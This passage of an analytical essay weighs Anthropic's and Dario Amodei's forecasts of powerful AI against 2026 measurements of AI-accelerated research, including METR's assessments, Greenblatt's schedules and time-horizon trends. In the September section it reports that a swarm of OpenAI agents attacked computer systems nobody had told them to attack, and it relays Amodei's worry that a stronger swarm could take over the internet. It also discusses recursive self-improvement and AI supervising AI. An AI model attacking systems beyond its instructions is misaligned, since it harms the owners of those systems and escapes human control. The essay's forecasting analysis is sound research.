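He thought spending across the industry as a whole already matched the forecasts. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure would roughly triple each year, to around 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

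Patel remarked that this caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. It also suits Amodei's stated odds. Someone who gives a date a 50% chance, and would lose the company by being off by a year, shouldn't spend as though the date were certain. Anthropic's purchases are therefore little evidence of whether Amodei believes his forecast, though they do show that he wouldn't risk the company on a particular year.

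### From faster coding to faster AI research

Patel asked why, if coding models made AI companies so much more productive, the company with the best one hadn't pulled ahead. He also cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, but he estimated that coding models gave only "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. He appears to have meant the whole process of making better AI, in which case what would otherwise be a year's progress takes 10 to 10.5 months.

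Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that helps explain why the speed-up was so small even though some engineers had stopped writing code. If a fraction p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, a project might take 100 days, with 20 spent on coding and 80 on things like choosing experiments, judging the results and waiting for models to train. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, those 20 days shrink to 4 and the project takes 84 days, a speed-up of 19%. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 80 days.

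Amodei expected the speed-up to snowball, perhaps to 20%, then 25%, then 40%, as Anthropic removed these bottlenecks. He called this a "soft takeoff", with steep but smooth growth.

Four months later, Anthropic published much larger numbers in *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

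These figures are compatible with Amodei's 15–20%, because they measure people's output and he was estimating the progress of AI as a whole. If staff work took up half the time needed to produce a better model, doing that work four times as fast would make the whole process only 1.6 times as fast. The staff were also rating Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger model.

Anthropic's tests show more clearly which bottlenecks were easing. In one, Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. It sped the code up by a factor of about 3 in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. However, the goal and the measure of success were fixed in advance, which makes this an ideal task for RL.

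In a more open-ended test, researchers studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

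To look for early signs of judgment, Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the scores don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers, and the rise between the two models is more informative than either score.

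Favaro and Clark accepted that choosing which problems to work on was still a human strength, and that today's training methods might never produce it. They argued that this mattered less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Amdahl's law partly supports them. If setting the direction were only 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. But AI can't do the rest instantly as long as experiments have to wait for chips.

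They gave no year for recursive self-improvement, which a timeline in the document marks "20XX?". According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark argued that AI systems could become capable of it "in the near future". He discussed the subject again on a Reason podcast on June 24, and Reason's show notes refer to what might happen "if and when" AI can build itself. These statements are much vaguer than the one to two years Amodei suggested in January.

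### September: had progress outrun his expectations?

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He added that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

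Amodei also makes a new short-term forecast in the essay. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, he worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027). The summary in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives only the shorter figure, "as soon as six months from now".

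Amodei made the same appeal on television. In CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026), broadcast on September 13, he said, "We need to slow down." In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), CBS News labeled a clip with the claim that he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress", but that is the network's wording and weak evidence that he admitted to being surprised.

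Even if the paraphrase is accurate, it doesn't necessarily contradict what he told Patel in February, when he was describing the three years since their first interview. He dated the acceleration to the following summer. He had also predicted that AI's contribution to research would keep growing. But in February he expected that growth to be smooth, with a speed-up of 20% becoming 25% and then 40%, and "drastically faster" suggests something more abrupt.

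## How outsiders judged the forecasts, and how they have fared

Critics of these forecasts mainly complain that the date keeps moving back, that the speakers profit from hype, and that the claims are too vague to test.

### Does the date keep receding?

In August 2023 Amodei spoke of two or three years (2025 or 2026), and in February 2026 of one to three (2027 to 2029), which sounds as if the date never gets closer. He also gave a range in March 2025, at a public event rather than on a podcast, hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "two years, three years, maybe four years" (2027 to 2029), with 70 or 80% confidence.

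| Forecast | Milestone | Window |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast | Seems like a well-educated person for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| November 2024, Lex Fridman's podcast | Powerful AI, if the trend continued without delay | January 2026 to December 2027 |
| March 2025, CFR event | Nobel-level AI that can do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| February 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast | A country of geniuses in a data center | February 2027 to February 2029 |

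Between the first row and the last, the start of the window moved 18 months later and the end moved 30 months later. The change of milestone from an hour's conversation to powerful AI accounts for 5 months of the shift in the start and 16 months of the shift in the end. The remaining 13 months at the start and 14 at the end are a real delay, because the last three rows describe essentially the same milestone.

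All of that delay came between November 2024 and March 2025, when the start of Amodei's range moved 14 months later and the end moved 15 months later. In November he told Fridman to expect a mild delay, and in March he gave CFR the later range as his own view. Over the next eleven months, the range moved one month earlier.

Anthropic's official forecast looks worse than Amodei's. In the same month as the CFR event, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a range that ends at about the time Amodei's begins. Late 2026 is nearly over. Models have probably met the 2023 milestone, though Amodei never said who would judge the conversation.

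### Do the speakers gain from hype?

In a print interview with Politico, Clark repeated the forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 and said everyone was underrating how significant it would be. The software developer Simon Willison linked to the interview in a blog post, *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*. He wrote that he usually ignores this much hype about the future, especially from AI labs that are "both raising money and trying to influence US technical policy", but he took Clark more seriously than most because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

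Willison is right about the incentive, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that someone has exaggerated. To check, an outsider has to compare what a company says with what it knows, and METR had a chance to do this in 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

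METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is the best answer to Willison, because Anthropic told the public less than its own numbers supported. The company is still not a neutral source. Its safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a danger threshold, so it had a reason to report a figure below that, just as it has a reason to sound exciting to investors. Readers therefore can't correct for its interests simply by discounting every claim.

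### Making the forecast testable

Anthropic's wording is open to the third complaint. In its blog post about its submission to the White House, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The submission itself says only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

Ryan Greenblatt noticed the difference in November 2025, when he tried to turn the forecast into something that could fail. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50%. He then inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI would be able to:

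- carry on AI research with virtually no human help, about as fast as people would or faster;
- do virtually all the remote work at any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely, with enough chips to take over perhaps a quarter of that work in America.

If AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt thought the first item would be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

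He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons, which projected 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, and only 3 hours at 80%. He guessed that horizons on the messier tasks inside an AI company were about half as long as on METR's tests. But for powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, AI would have to do all research engineering, including projects that last many months, by about December 2026.

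Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He thought one to four years could pass between fully automated engineering and powerful AI. Powerful AI would probably arrive by early 2027 only with an algorithmic breakthrough of a kind he expected about once a decade.

He thought it unwise to wait until July 2027 to find out, and he knew of no Anthropic forecasts for early 2026 except one about code, so he built a schedule for the company. He started with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which progress from the abilities of late 2025 to powerful AI takes 27 months. Anthropic's date left only 17, so he compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length.

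| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of task AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | An hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |

A threefold speed-up here covers only engineering, and means that AI helps the company as much as if its research engineers could think, type and talk three times as fast. Greenblatt himself expected that by the end of 2026 the speed-up would be 1.75x and AI would be able to do tasks nearly a day long.

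### 2026 against the schedule

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He had also seen AI complete programming projects that would take people months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. On such projects, the AI can write its own tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the work.

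He had expected time horizons on these projects to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. He kept his estimate below 30% because, unlike these projects, most AI research requires expensive experiments. Choosing and interpreting them takes judgment, which he saw improving much more slowly.

The trend he had relied on was also out of date. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons for recent models were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold on the old trend. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks about a work week long, well beyond the 16 hours Greenblatt had projected for December.

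That still falls far short of the schedule. If horizons inside a company are half as long as on METR's tests, a 40-hour week becomes 20 hours, which is between the March and June rows. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would have required about 160% of the scenario's pace.

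Estimates of the speed-up from AI vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, research staff estimated from their own impressions that their output was about four times what it would be without AI, while the schedule required only 1.8x. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR argued that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In METR's own survey of technical workers, also from May, respondents thought AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

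Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged. He calculated that an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output by the second quarter of 2026 (Kwa, 2026). His estimate assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

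An experiment is better evidence, though narrower in scope. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and assigned models at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This figure is the gain from one model to a later one on a task with a clear score, not the total benefit of using AI.

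### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most ambitious measurement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In February, Amodei had put AI's contribution at 15–20%. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same for months.

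The public part of METR's case uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the speedup as 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the data, and that the figure falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the argument.

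METR's figure describes AI progress as a whole and Greenblatt's schedule describes engineers, so comparing them requires a conversion. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) shows roughly how to do it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, its pace must more than double to double the overall pace of improvement. For example, if algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

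Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple the rate of progress. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra puts the required speedup at perhaps 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

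On this reasoning, Anthropic exceeded the 5x that Greenblatt's schedule required in September. Greenblatt's own rule, that a tenfold speed-up of engineers makes AI progress 70% faster, supports this conclusion. But if the calculation starts from 1.4x, its first two steps give only about 3x, which was the requirement for June.

In the fall of 2026, AI progress was well behind the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 when measured by the length of the tasks AI can finish, but it may have been on schedule or ahead when measured by the speed of research. Task length seems the safer guide to whether powerful AI is near, because powerful AI must by definition work alone, and AI could greatly speed up research while people still choose the problems. METR's doubling also applies only to well-specified tasks. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that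 models did worse on METR's more open-ended tests.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Answering a question about jobs at CFR in March 2025, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which means between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, until AI learned to do that too.

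Later that year Amodei called the forecast "absolutely true". In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt found it "probably false in a straightforward sense". He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple factual questions, when he has an incentive to make progress look fast and his forecast look right.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the forecast had come true at Anthropic, but that it was a weak criterion because writing 90% of the lines of code is very different from doing 90% of an engineer's job.

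He was right that it is a weak criterion. Greenblatt had pointed out that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40% in the fall of 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of their code. The claim about Anthropic is harder to accept. The company's document put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, eight months after the later deadline. The share might be higher if it included throwaway scripts that are never merged, and "more than 80%" could mean 91%. Even so, Amodei had said "the code" at CFR and did not suggest that he meant only Anthropic's.

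### How other forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared many people's AI forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

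Some forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

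Epoch AI judged forecasts for 2025 alone less harshly. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and fairly close for two other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking skills. So people who forecast a year ahead did reasonably well, and some of the failure that Todd describes came later or concerned mathematics.

Todd's rule also becomes much less useful over longer periods. Applying it to Amodei's February 2026 forecast of "one to three years" gives a range from February 2027 to February 2035.

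Amodei's colleagues largely share his optimism, though not his dates. In *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. One such discovery by 2030 is a much easier target than powerful AI by early 2027. In 2025, Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI that soon.

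In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already met it.

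In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in such filings, so this deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast. But Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not confirm METR's estimate that progress had already doubled.
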